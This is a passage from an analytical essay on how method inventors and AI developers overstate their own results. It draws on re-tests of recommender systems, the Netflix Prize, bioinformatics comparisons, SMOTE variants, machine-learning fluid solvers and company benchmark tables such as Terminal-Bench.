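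A later case strengthens the objection. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, ran a 2020 method called DGCF with the one group of settings its inventors had shared. On data from Gowalla, a service where users recorded the places they visited, DGCF's recall at 20 was 13.3 percent, compared with the published 17.9 percent. With settings that another team had found by systematic tuning, it reached 17.3 percent, so relying on the shared settings would have understated DGCF's recall by about 4 points.

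Comparing the tuned baseline with the inventor's own published score avoids this problem, since the inventor had an incentive to make that score high. RP3β scored 18.3 on the same data, slightly above even DGCF's published score. This comparison can still be unfair to the baseline, because the code for at least six of the neural methods in the two earlier studies used the test set to choose how long to train.

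Some neural methods did improve on the simple ones. Mult-VAE beat the best nearest-neighbour or graph method by 10 to 20 percent in the 2019 re-test. It beat SLIM by up to 5 percent on some measures, but the two were almost equal on Netflix ratings when the team used NDCG both to tune and to score the methods (0.3756 against 0.3745). Shehzad and colleagues also cite a study by Anelli and colleagues in which some complex graph-based models beat traditional methods even after extensive tuning.

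### Matrix factorization on Movielens 10M

Leaving out an old method is a visible choice. Running it badly is much harder to detect, as Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) showed in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*. They studied Movielens 10M, a set of ten million film ratings on which researchers had tested new methods for five years. The task here is to predict how many stars a user will give, and the score is the root mean squared error:

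RMSE = √(average of (actual rating − predicted rating)²)

The best published score, where lower is better, improved from 0.7815 for a 2013 method to 0.7634 for a 2017 one. All the new methods clearly beat the published scores for matrix factorization. Many papers gave standard deviations, and the improvements were statistically significant.

A discrepancy between two of the baseline scores was a warning sign. The baselines labelled RSVD and Biased MF were essentially the same method, but one scored 0.8256 and the other 0.803. This gap of 0.023 was larger than the 0.018 that new methods had gained in four years.

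Rendle and colleagues then ran matrix factorization themselves. The table gives their results beside the published ones:

| Method | Published RMSE | Re-run RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, gradient training | 0.803–0.8256 | 0.7720 |
| Matrix factorization, Bayesian training | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| Best newer method (MRMA, 2017) | 0.7634 | not re-run |

Bayesian training averages the predictions of many plausible versions of the model. Plain matrix factorization trained this way beat every newer result, though its 0.0001 lead over MRMA is practically a tie. With ordinary gradient training, it beat some of the newer methods and lost to others.

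SMA, a method from 2016, shows how much a badly run baseline can contribute to a claimed gain. Its inventors reported scores of 0.7682 for SMA and 0.8197 for Bayesian matrix factorization (lower is better), a claimed gain of 0.0515. The baseline scored 0.7633 when re-run, which changes SMA's gain to −0.0049. If SMA's own score is right, the inventor advantage is 0.0564, all of it from the baseline.

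Additions that researchers had known for about a decade lowered the error further. Adding the date of each rating brought it to 0.7587, and also adding lists of who had rated what brought it to 0.7485. These versions used information that plain matrix factorization lacks, and the lists showed who had rated what in the test set, though not how many stars they gave. Rendle and colleagues found that leaving out the test entries made the results only slightly worse. The plain version is still the fairest comparison, and its result is enough to remove the apparent progress.

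Rendle and colleagues got the better baseline scores without an enormous search. For gradient training, they tried only eight settings, combining four strengths of regularization (which limits how closely the model fits the training data) with two learning rates. They took the ranges from settings that had worked on an earlier problem, and they knew that longer lists of numbers would keep helping if the other settings were right. An inexperienced team would not have gained that knowledge by giving both methods the same number of trials.

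The re-test was not neutral in Boulesteix and Eugster's sense. Koren had invented some of the older methods, and Rendle had written the software that ran them. Both had an interest in these methods doing well and were unusually skilled at using them. But the data and software were public and the scoring was fixed, so their interest in the result could not easily have produced the low errors on withheld ratings. Their scores show what matrix factorization can do when experts use it. Rendle and colleagues accepted that the newer methods might improve with more careful tuning, so the re-test does not show that the new ideas were worthless.

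### What the Netflix Prize showed about running a simple method

Much of that skill came from a competition Netflix launched in 2006. Netflix released about 100 million film ratings, kept the test ratings secret, and offered a prize to the first team whose predictions had an error 10 percent lower than its own system's. The winners took about three years and combined hundreds of models to lower the RMSE from 0.9514 to 0.8554.

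During that time, many teams worked on plain matrix factorization. An early version by Simon Funk scored 0.93 on the public validation ratings, equivalent to about 0.923 on the leaderboard ratings. Later teams lowered the leaderboard score for the same basic model to 0.9094, then 0.8998 and finally 0.8985. This improvement of roughly 0.025 is about a quarter of the whole improvement that won the prize. Many skilled teams took a couple of years to achieve it by running a known method better.

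Rendle and colleagues attribute the difference between Netflix and Movielens 10M to incentives. Netflix contestants gained from any reduction in error, even if the method was ordinary, whereas academics have little to publish when they get a better score from an old method, so nobody corrected the Movielens baselines. Later competitions fit this explanation. Jannach, De Souza P. Moreira and Oldridge (2020), in *Why Are Deep Learning Models Not Consistently Winning Recommender Systems Competitions Yet?*, observed that neural methods won almost every comparison in research papers but won recommender competitions less consistently. Competition tasks differ from academic ones, so this contrast does not show how much of the gap is due to the baselines.

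An inventor can therefore underrate a baseline even without wanting the new method to win. Someone new to a method may not know that the data need centring around zero first, that the examples need shuffling, that training should stop early, or which starting values work. Experts find such details too obvious to write down. An inventor who searches carefully over the learning rate and embedding size can still miss all of them and report a poor score with no reason to suspect it. The same inventor knows all the corresponding details of the new method.

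A small standard deviation does not rule out this error, because repeating a badly set-up run gives nearly the same bad score each time. One paper gave a standard deviation of 0.0004 for Bayesian matrix factorization, but the published score in the table above was more than 0.05 too high. Rendle and colleagues suggest discouraging inventors from running as many baselines as they can, because each one they add may be a method they don't understand.

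### Later re-tests

Four years after the first re-tests, Shehzad and Jannach examined how inventors reported their tuning in 21 papers on top-n recommendation from five leading conferences in 2022. Only two papers documented the ranges of settings searched, the search itself and the final settings for both the new method and the baselines. Six had no information on how the baselines were tuned. Ten had working links to code, but none of that code included the baselines or the search for settings.

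They then ran seven neural methods on three data sets, once with settings picked arbitrarily from the usual ranges and once after tuning. They also tested EASE, a linear method from 2019 with a single important hyperparameter. The table gives NDCG for lists of ten items:

| Method | MovieLens 1M | Amazon music | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best neural method, untuned | 0.071 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Worst neural method, tuned | 0.100 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
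| Most popular items | 0.162 | 0.013 | 0.045 |
| Best neural method, tuned | 0.300 | 0.056 | 0.149 |
| EASE, tuned | 0.343 | 0.086 | 0.164 |

On each data set, the least accurate tuned method beat the most accurate untuned one. The inventor of any of the seven methods could therefore have reported beating the other six by tuning only that one, even if it was less accurate than a list of the most popular items. Picking a baseline's settings arbitrarily is probably harsher than what most inventors do, since many use default values or those in the baseline's original paper. The experiment shows what could happen in an extreme case but doesn't estimate how often it does.

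In a 2025 study, Shehzad and colleagues re-tested published results for methods that try to infer a user's intention, such as buying a present or just browsing. They found 13 suitable papers from leading conferences and journals, and could run the code for 5. Each of these five methods performed worse than at least one traditional method. In two cases, the inventors' own code and settings did not reproduce the published results.

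Two of the five methods form another chain. On the same Gowalla data, DCCF (2023) had a recall at 20 of 18.9 percent and BIGCF (2024) had 20.6, a gain of 1.7 points. Both scores were close to the published ones. User-based neighbours, a method from the 1990s, scored 21.3, and RP3β scored 24.5. BIGCF's inventors had compared it with 15 baselines, and most of the scores that also appeared in the DCCF paper were identical.

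The inventors of all five methods had also given some or all of their baselines a fixed embedding size, and some said this made the comparison fair. But on Movielens 10M, Rendle and colleagues had reduced the error of gradient-trained matrix factorization from 0.7756 to 0.7720 just by raising the embedding size from 64 to 512.

The neural methods were also slow. On a data set of fashion purchases, one of them, KGIN, took almost 33 hours to train and had a recall of 10.2 percent, or 11.4 percent according to its inventors. An item-based nearest-neighbour method took under two and a half minutes and had a recall of 12.2 percent.

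In *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress*, Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) examined recommenders based on diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. They found that well-tuned simpler methods consistently beat the scores reported in the original diffusion papers. Poor tuning of the diffusion models in the re-test cannot explain this result, because the researchers compared the baselines with the inventors' own figures. They also questioned whether diffusion suits the task, which rewards a model for finding user choices hidden from it, while diffusion models are built to generate varied new examples.

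Jannach worked on the 2019, 2021, 2023 and both 2025 studies, and Ferrari Dacrema worked on all of these except the 2023 one, so these studies are not independent of one another. But Rendle and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about rating prediction using different data and methods. Rendle later confirmed with another team that Neural Collaborative Filtering did not consistently beat simple baselines.

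### Whether practice has improved

Researchers share code more often than they did fifteen years ago, when it was very uncommon, but there is less sign that the code works more often. The re-testers could run the methods from 7 of 18 papers (39 percent) in 2019 and 5 of 13 (38 percent) in 2025, though such small samples could easily hide a moderate change in either direction. None of the 13 papers in the 2025 study came with code for its baselines, and neither did any of the 21 papers from 2022. Berling and Svahn (2025) also describe tuning as often underreported or inconsistently applied.

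Re-testing has become more normal. In 2020 the field's main conference, RecSys, opened a separate track for papers on reproducibility. In *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, Said and Bellogín (2026) counted 2 papers in the track's first year and 22 in 2025. But after 2023 much of the growth came from new data sets, software and guidelines, and papers that repeated earlier experiments became a minority. The organisers narrowed the track's scope again in 2026.

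Seventeen papers in the track each re-tested a single earlier work, and 13 of these added at least one algorithm that the original had not included, which can reveal a missing baseline. Of the 50 papers that Said and Bellogín analysed, 29 did not report how they had divided the data into training and test sets, even though the track is devoted to reproducibility. Said and Bellogín conclude that the track has made research more transparent but has done little to change how experiments are designed.

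Shared software may make it easier to run baselines properly. *Eval4DiRec* (2026), for example, offers common code and data for evaluating diffusion recommenders. But shared software can also contain badly implemented baselines. When Shehzad and Jannach selected methods from a widely used package for their 2023 experiment, they had to leave several out because the package's versions scored only about a tenth of what the original papers reported.

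## How large the advantage is across a literature, and what causes it

The re-tests of GANs, language models, image-search losses and recommenders show that the inventor advantage can be large, but they can't show how common it is, because researchers often re-test methods they already doubt. Suppose a literature contains 100 new methods, and 20 of them would lose their lead in a fair re-test. If sceptics re-test the ten they doubt most and seven fail, a reader who sees only those re-tests will estimate a failure rate of 70 percent instead of 20.

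A re-test also needs working code and data, which may bias the rate in the other direction, because teams that share them are probably more careful than teams that don't. The recommender re-testers avoided picking suspicious papers by collecting every eligible one from four conferences, but they could run only 7 of the 18 methods. Re-tests that confirm the original result may also be published less often, because they are less newsworthy than those that overturn it. Estimating the rate requires a set of comparisons chosen without regard to their results.

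### The same two methods, compared twice

In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (2021), Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues found such a set among methods for cleaning data from one type of laboratory chip. The chip measures methylation, a chemical mark on DNA, at about 450,000 places in a person's genome. Its raw readings contain technical errors, and researchers have proposed dozens of ways to remove them.

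The study follows pairs of methods in which a paper introduces method B and compares it with an existing method A. Later, another team proposes method C and compares it with both A and B. C's inventors want C to win, but they have no stake in whether B beats A. Buchka and colleagues recorded which of A and B won in the paper that introduced B and in each later paper they found whose authors had invented neither. B's win rates in the introducing papers and the later papers cover the same pairs, so general progress in the field can't explain a difference between them.

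They counted wins in two ways, first by each paper's overall ranking and then by sub-study, since many papers tested several aspects of the methods separately. A tie counts as half a win:

| Wins for the newer method | In the paper introducing it | In neutral comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Sub-studies | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

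The gap between the two columns is an inventor advantage measured in wins instead of points of score. It is 30 percentage points for whole papers and 22 for sub-studies. But the newer methods also won well over half of the neutral comparisons, which is what real progress would produce. If newer and older methods were equally good, the newer ones would win about 50 percent. For whole papers, inventors reported 44.7 points more than that and neutral authors found 14.3 more, so about a third of the apparent lead survived. The fraction is almost the same for sub-studies, at 11.2 points out of 33.2.

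Selective publication could account for the entire gap, even if the inventors ran every test fairly. Suppose newer methods would win 64 percent of fair comparisons, and teams publish a method only if it wins. The newer methods would then win 100 percent of the comparisons in the papers that introduced them. The paired design can't separate this effect from bias within the comparisons.

The neutral rate of 64.3 percent could be too high or too low. It covers only methods that later authors chose to include in their comparisons, and they probably left out many of the worst ones, which would make the rate too high for the literature as a whole. Careless testing could make it too low. Buchka and colleagues counted a comparison of methods A and B as neutral if it appeared in the paper introducing method C, although they note that inventors may take more care over settings and bugs in their own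 method than in competing ones. If the inventors of C run both A and B carelessly, the result is partly random and the win rate moves towards 50 percent.

Buchka and colleagues described the study as illustrative. They did not search the literature systematically. The person who extracted the results knew which papers were introducing a method, expected those papers to be optimistic, and had to judge some ambiguous graphs by eye. The same pairs of methods and the same papers appear many times in the counts, which ruled out ordinary confidence intervals. The study recorded only which method won, so a small lead counted as much as a large one. It covers a single class of methods in bioinformatics, where inventors choose their own data and measures more freely than in much of machine learning.

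### A claim that almost every inventor makes

Other surveys have counted inventors' claims without a matching set of neutral comparisons. *The self-assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011) reported that in computational systems biology, the inventors' own method is the best in "an unreasonable majority of cases". It pointed out that journals require inventors to compare their methods with others, which forces inventors to be "judge, jury and executioner".

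Boulesteix and Eugster surveyed classification papers published from 2010 to 2012 in seven journals, including two in machine learning. None of the 43 papers that introduced a method reported that it had lost. Of the 12 papers that only compared existing methods, 5 named no clear winner. However, only about a third of the 43 claimed that the new method was more accurate in general. The rest claimed either some other advantage, such as speed, or only that the method performed about as well as others.

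A more recent survey covers a method that many machine learning users know. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, reviewed 76 papers on SMOTE and related techniques for data in which one class is rare. If 1 percent of card payments are fraudulent, a program can be right 99 percent of the time by calling every payment honest. SMOTE, from 2002, adds artificial examples of the rare class to the training data. It takes a rare example x_i and one of its nearest rare neighbours x_j, and places a new example at a random point on the line between them:

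new example = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i), with λ between 0 and 1

Researchers have proposed many variants, which differ in how they choose the examples, the neighbours or the position of the new point. Of the 69 studies in the review that proposed a method, 68 reported that their own was the best overall. In 41 of these, the inventors mentioned an exception, such as a measure on which their method did worse than another.

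The remaining study introduced a variant called CISO and found it no better than simple alternatives, including leaving the data alone. It was also the only study whose inventors had registered their protocol, publicly fixing how they would run the test before seeing the results. This fits the idea that freedom to adjust the test produces many of the wins, but it is a single study and still a preprint. Researchers willing to register a protocol may also be more willing than others to publish a disappointing result.

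When 68 of 69 inventors claim that their method is the best, a reader learns almost nothing about which one is. If exactly one of the 69 methods is the best and its inventors say so, the odds that a given method is the best are 1 to 68 before the reader sees any of the papers. The papers' claims let the reader rule out only the one method whose inventors did not call it the best, so the odds for any other method improve to 1 to 67. Later papers don't settle the order either. Intharah and colleagues found that a method that leads in one study ranks below the newly proposed method in every later study that includes it.

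Inventors' rankings of other people's methods can be more informative than their rankings of their own. *The self-assessment trap* (2011), a post on the blog Simply Statistics, describes a series of talks about programs that match short stretches of DNA to their place in a genome. Every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own program first and a program called Bowtie second. The blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best, since it was the only program that people with no stake in it kept ranking highly.

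### The size of the gains in the SMOTE papers

No study appears to have applied the paired design of Buchka and colleagues to a machine learning literature. The SMOTE papers come closest, because many inventors compared their variants with the same baseline. In 29 of these papers, Intharah and colleagues found scores for both the new method and plain SMOTE on individual data sets. The new method won 1,102 of these comparisons, lost 293 and tied 100. Excluding ties, it won 79.0 percent (95 percent interval 73.3 to 84.5). Of the 29 papers, 24 reported at least one loss, so inventors do publish unfavourable results for single data sets, even though nearly all of them claim the overall win.

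No one has counted neutral wins for the same pairs, but in 2019 György Kovács independently measured the size of the gains by testing 85 variants on 104 data sets with four learning programs. One of his measures was AUC, the chance that a program scores a randomly chosen rare example higher than a randomly chosen common one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect program has an AUC of 1. The best variant beat plain SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009, depending on the learning program. Even this probably overstates the gain, because picking the best of 85 variants after seeing the scores favours lucky ones.

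The inventors' own gains were usually modest too. For 18 methods, the review gives the typical improvement over plain SMOTE in the inventor's paper, on scales from 0 to 1. Half of these improvements were 0.010 or less, and the largest was 0.078. The inventors used different measures and data from Kovács, so the difference between the two sets of gains is not a proper measure of inventor advantage. But the figures suggest that many of these inventors exaggerated the importance of a small improvement more than its size.

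A stronger baseline reduces the gains further. Intharah and colleagues ran ten other methods of this kind with random forests and gradient boosting, two powerful learning algorithms. None beat plain SMOTE on AUC, and SMOTE did no better than leaving the data alone. Only 54 percent of the papers published since 2021 included a baseline without artificial examples, compared with 86 percent before 2010. Papers can therefore keep reporting improvements on SMOTE while fewer of them check whether SMOTE was needed, much as recommender papers kept reporting gains over one another without including the best old methods.

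These results depend on a hand-picked collection of influential papers that covers little of the recent literature. AI agents did most of the data extraction, following the researchers' rules. When other agents repeated part of it without seeing the first results, they agreed with the first agents on 84 percent of the entries about data sets. Most of the changes made afterward filled in missing entries.

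### How often the baseline is weak

The win rates do not show what was wrong with the original comparisons. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) measures how often one fault occurs in papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow, which describe, for example, how air moves around a wing. Standard solvers, the programs that mathematicians have spent decades developing for these equations, divide space into a grid and calculate an approximate answer at each point. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer, so the machine learning methods are meant to give an equally accurate answer faster.

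McGreivy and Hakim looked for every paper that made such a speed comparison and found 82. Of these, 76 claimed to beat a standard solver, 4 reported worse results, and 2 reported similar or mixed results. They then checked whether each of the 76 had followed two rules for a fair comparison: give both methods the same accuracy or the same running time, and use an efficient standard solver.

Sixty of the 76 papers (79 percent) broke at least one rule. Twenty-five used an inefficient solver, and the other 35 used an acceptable or doubtful one but compared running times at different accuracies. For example, an inventor might run a standard solver on a very fine grid, train a network on its answers, and then report that the network gives a rougher answer 1,000 times as fast. As McGreivy and Hakim point out, the standard solver could also be orders of magnitude faster on a coarser grid, so the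 comparison doesn't show how much of the speedup comes from the network.

The largest claimed speed-ups tended to come from the weakest comparisons, so the most impressive results in this literature are mostly the least reliable. Papers with fair baselines reported speed-ups such as 2, 4.1 and 4 to 5 times, while some with weak baselines claimed 8,000, 32,253 and a million times.

McGreivy and Hakim also re-ran ten of the comparisons with a better standard solver. It was at least 100 times as fast as the paper's solver in nine of them, and it beat the machine learning method in seven and lost in three. They chose mostly highly cited papers about simple problems, not a random sample, so the seven failures don't give a failure rate for the literature. The 79 percent is a better estimate, but it measures the use of weak baselines, not false claims. The reviewers gave papers the benefit of the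 doubt when they were unsure, and they left out one popular type of method because researchers already knew it was slower than standard solvers. Both choices make the field look better than it otherwise might have.

### Choosing data sets and measures

Even with a strong baseline, a comparison can favour the new method because its inventor chooses the data and the scoring. Nießl and colleagues showed how much these choices can matter in a cross-design experiment, which evaluated each of four biostatistical methods using the test designed by a rival method's inventors.

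PINSPlus and NEMO both sort cancer patients into subtypes, and useful subtypes should separate patients who survive for different lengths of time. In its inventors' study design, PINSPlus found significant survival differences in 25 of 34 data sets, and in 21 of those its result was the strongest of any method. In NEMO's study design, PINSPlus was among the three methods that found significant differences in the fewest data sets. All ten of NEMO's cancer types were among PINSPlus's 34, and PINSPlus had found a significant difference in nine of them with its inventors' version of the data. Most of the drop in performance therefore came from how each team selected patients and measurements and prepared the data.

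The other two methods, SFMEB and MBCdeg, look for genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another. Their inventors tested them mainly on simulated data, in which the right answer is known. SFMEB had the highest typical score in 13 of the 15 simulations used by its inventors, but the lowest in 17 of the 24 used by MBCdeg's inventors. MBCdeg scored below every competing method in 10 of the 15 simulations used by SFMEB's inventors.

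Nießl and colleagues then changed one part of the design at a time. PINSPlus ranked first on survival in every combination that used its inventors' data, whichever competing methods and measures they chose. In the gene task, changing the competing methods made little difference to the ranks, while changing the simulated data changed them a lot. So the choice of competing methods was not the main problem for these methods.

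NEMO was the only one of the four methods that kept its advantage. On PINSPlus's design, it still beat the other methods in the test, though it found significant differences in only 16 of the 34 data sets, compared with PINSPlus's 25. NEMO's inventors had added its results to a benchmark they published the year before, so they could not have chosen the data or measures after seeing how NEMO performed. Nießl and colleagues compare this with registering a protocol.

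The SMOTE review tested whether inventors benefit from altering their data. Some inventors had merged classes, removed examples or generated artificial data sets. The new methods won 75.3 percent of the comparisons on altered or artificial data and 80.1 percent on original data. If inventors had altered data to produce wins, we would expect the reverse. Intharah and colleagues found, however, that wins were more common on data sets where many examples of the rare class lay close to the common class or were isolated among its members. An inventor who has good reasons to use such difficult data will therefore report more wins than one who uses clean data.

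Selective reporting is harder to rule out. In the 43 papers that compared a new method with some form of SMOTE on individual data sets, 19 percent of the listed data sets had no result in the comparison table. Three papers accounted for most of the missing results, which may have innocent explanations.

The choice of measure had a clearer effect in this literature. A common score is the G-mean:

G-mean = √(share of rare cases found × share of common cases correctly left alone)

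Suppose a program screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. With a cautious threshold, it finds 40 of the 100 and raises 18 false alarms among the 900 healthy people. Its G-mean is √(0.40 × 0.98) = 0.63. With a lower threshold, the same program finds 80 and raises 135 false alarms. Its G-mean rises to √(0.80 × 0.85) = 0.82, although the program is no better at telling sick people from healthy ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, falls from 69 to 37 percent.

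SMOTE has much the same effect as lowering the threshold for predicting the rare class, because a program trained on more rare examples predicts that class more often. In the reviewers' own benchmark, SMOTE beat leaving the data unchanged in 83.5 percent of cases by G-mean, but in only 49.7 percent by AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. By PR-AUC, which combines precision with the share of rare cases found across all thresholds, it won in 34.3 percent. More than half of the studies in the review reported the G-mean, usually because it was popular. An inventor can therefore pick a measure that makes a method look better by following the custom of the field.

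### Errors that nobody looks for

Researchers check surprising results more carefully than welcome ones. For example, the training library bug that lowered the baseline's scores in several papers on reasoning models survived because it produced the result researchers expected. Kapoor and Narayanan (2021), in *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, found a similar pattern in political science papers that try to predict civil wars.

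Kapoor and Narayanan identified 15 recent papers on predicting civil war that had tested their predictions on separate data, 12 of which came with complete code and data. They found serious errors in four of the 12. These were the only four that claimed newer machine learning methods, such as random forests, predicted civil war better than the much older logistic regression. All four had appeared in leading journals. None of the errors was visible in the text of the papers, so Kapoor and Narayanan found them by reading the code.

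All four errors were forms of leakage, in which information about the answers gets into the data a program uses to predict them. In one paper, more than 95 percent of the values in the test data were missing. The researchers had filled them in with a statistical model built from the training and test data together, including the record of where wars had broken out. Two other papers reused a data set the first team had filled in, and one of these was written to criticise an earlier version of that team's work. In the fourth paper, the variables used to predict civil wars included other researchers' lists of civil wars.

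With the leakage removed, the newer methods did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the other, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.015. The fourth paper also had a faulty baseline, a regression model whose settings made it predict peace every time. The researchers would probably have looked for the mistake if the method they favoured had produced that result. After correction, none of the models in that paper beat simply predicting that each country would have the same outcome as the year before.

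Four errors falling at random among 12 papers would have a 1 in 495 chance of landing on exactly those four, but this figure overstates the evidence for one-sided checking. Three of the errors had a common origin, so they were not independent. Leakage probably helps a flexible method more than a simple one, so a paper with leakage is more likely to claim a win for the flexible method. And Kapoor and Narayanan did not re-run most of the papers in which they had noticed no error, so they may have missed some errors that favoured logistic regression.

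The mistakes inventors miss do not always favour their own method. Nießl and colleagues found that the code behind the SFMEB paper sometimes calculated AUC backwards, giving 0.7 where the correct value was 0.3. The error affected only the competing methods and made them look better than they were. With the correct values, SFMEB's lead was larger than its inventors had claimed.

### Interest, skill and the right kind of data

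Nießl and colleagues discuss three broad explanations for why a method does worse when other people test it. Its inventors want it to perform well, they know how to run it, and they test it on the kind of problem it was made for. All three produce an inventor advantage, but only the first involves bias.

Inventors' interest in winning can affect the method as well as the test. They try many versions on the same data and keep the changes that help, so the finished method may suit those data unusually well. This is the same problem as choosing hyperparameters on the test set, spread over months of development. In the SMOTE review, 49 percent of the studies had used results on the evaluation data to choose the new method's settings or the number of artificial examples. One inventor had picked the best of 294 configurations of the new method and the best of 2 for plain SMOTE. NEMO succeeded with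 a design fixed beforehand, and CISO had a disappointing result under a registered protocol. Both results fit this explanation, but they are only two cases.

Skill explains some results better. Nießl and colleagues had to choose settings for methods they had not invented, and they accept that the inventors might have chosen better ones. PINSPlus's inventors, for instance, might have rescaled NEMO's data first. But MBCdeg's scores did not improve when the team tried another value for its main setting. In the language model re-tests, independent researchers even got better results from newer designs than the inventors had. Inventors' lack of skill with the baseline may matter more. McGreivy and Hakim work in computational physics and knew which standard solvers were fast, just as Rendle and Koren knew how to run matrix factorization. Many inventors of machine learning methods have no similar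 experience with the methods they are trying to replace.

The third explanation is that the original result was correct for the inventors' kind of problem. Unlike most of its competitors, SFMEB does not need its data put on a common scale first, and some of its inventors' simulations included data that are hard to rescale properly. MBCdeg's simulations did not test this strength. SFMEB's fall in rank there is a warning to anyone whose data resemble MBCdeg's, but it does not show that the SFMEB paper was wrong. Papers seldom specify exactly which problems a method should work on, so readers often cannot tell whether a later test fell outside that range.

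These causes probably differ in importance from one literature to another. In the cross-design experiment, where each team had chosen or simulated its own data, the data mattered most and the competing methods mattered very little. In metric learning and language modelling, inventors nearly all used the same few public data sets, so they had less room to choose favourable data, and re-testers traced much of the advantage to badly tuned or copied baselines. In the fluid-flow papers, the usual fault was also in the baseline, but it came from ignoring the trade-off between speed and accuracy, which tuning would not have corrected.

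## When AI developers measure their own models

When a company releases a new AI model, it usually publishes a table of test scores that compares the model with its rivals. The company is in much the same position as the inventor of a method. It wants its own model to win, knows that model better than the others, and decides which tests to report and how to run them. The evidence about methods comes from research papers, so applying it to company reports is an inference. Researchers can check that inference against independent scores for the same models.

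### What takes the place of tuning

In a company's report, its own model corresponds to the new method, and the baselines are rival models and the company's older ones. The tester still chooses many settings, although the learning rate of a finished model isn't one of them. These settings include the harness, which can give the model tools and manage its memory; the reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering; and the number of attempts it gets. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page lists scores for each combination of model and harness, because the harness can change the result.

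Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. If a company spends weeks on elicitation for its own model but runs its rivals' models with default settings, its lead will grow for the same reason an inventor's lead grows when the new method is tuned more than the baselines.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, describes several choices OpenAI made when testing the model. The scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning OpenAI tested different levels of reasoning effort and reported the best result. On FrontierCode, a programming test, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message telling it to follow each project's conventions and avoid unnecessary test files. OpenAI wrote that the message resembled one in its coding product, Codex, and that it had not optimised the wording for the test. Astra still scored slightly below Anthropic's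 Claude Fable 5 on both versions of FrontierCode (64.5 percent against 64.9, and 53.3 against 53.5).

According to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards instead of running the models itself. In metric learning research, copying spread unfairly low scores for old methods that nobody was defending. Rival AI companies do defend their models and have a strong incentive to publicize high scores for them. So in company reports, we should expect the inventor advantage to come mostly from the developer's score for its own model, and less from underrated baselines.

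### Terminal-Bench in different harnesses

Terminal-Bench gives a model jobs to do by typing commands into a computer, such as repairing software or processing data. The official Terminal-Bench leaderboard for version 2.1 includes two models that ran both in their developer's harness and in Terminus 2, a harness from the benchmark's own team. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

| Model | Developer's harness | Terminus 2 |
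|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 83.4 | 78.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 83.1 | 80.4 |

GPT-5.5 scored 5.2 points higher in OpenAI's harness, and Fable 5 scored 2.7 points higher in Anthropic's. GPT-5.5 is ahead in the first column and behind in the second, but the leaderboard's margins of error of about 2 points either way are too wide to rank the two models in either column.

The inventor advantage can be calculated for an earlier version of the test, Terminal-Bench 2.0. BestHub's *GPT-5.5 Launches Overnight, Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Key Programming Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 launched with a score of 82.7 percent, against 69.4 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, a claimed gain of 13.3 points. On its *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page, Vals AI, a company that tests other companies' models, lists scores of 73.2 and 68.5 percent with Terminus 2, a gain of 4.7 points.

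advantage = (82.7 − 73.2) + (68.5 − 69.4) = 9.5 − 0.9 = 8.6

Nearly two thirds of the claimed gain disappeared, and all of the loss came from the developer's score for its own model, as expected. But the harness could explain much of the loss. If OpenAI used its own harness at launch, and it added about 5 points, as on version 2.1, then anyone who ran GPT-5.5 in Codex could get more than half of the 9.5 points.

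OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for Terminal-Bench 2.1 point to different winners. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) shows OpenAI reporting 88.0 percent for GPT-5.5 and 84.3 for Anthropic's Mythos 5. A second table from R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's own score for Mythos 5, 88.0, beside 83.4 for GPT-5.5 in Codex's command-line version. Mythos 5 loses by 3.7 points in the first table and wins by 4.6 in the second. OpenAI's score for Mythos 5 was lower than Anthropic's own, so a developer's table can understate the baseline.

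By the time of version 4.0, the direction had changed. Artificial Analysis, another independent testing company, ran all 66 tasks three times with each model. The table gives its results beside those in OpenAI's announcement, in percent:

| Model | OpenAI's table | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9 | 59.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8 | 52.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's previous model) | 37.3 | 39.9 |

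Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is 2.1 points in OpenAI's table and 7.1 in the independent one, so the inventor advantage is −5.0. Compared with Artificial Analysis, OpenAI reported a score 1.2 points lower for its own model and 3.8 points higher for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's safety filters may explain part of the 3.8-point difference. When a filter stops Fable 5.1, another model takes over, and Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 with that fallback. On version 2.1, Fable 5 scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model, because Fable 5's filters sometimes switched a task to the weaker Opus 4.8.

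The gap of 1.2 points between the two scores for Astra is less than one task out of 66. The same model can finish a task on one run and fail it on the next. If Astra had a 59 percent chance on every task, the standard error over 198 runs would be:

√(0.59 × 0.41 / 198) = 0.035, or 3.5 points

The true standard error is smaller, because a model finishes some tasks nearly every time and others never, but even at half that size it would exceed the gap. The advantage of −5.0 combines four such scores and could have a standard error of up to 7 points, so it is not evidence that OpenAI understated its model's performance. It does count against the idea that developers always make their own models look better in the tables they publish.

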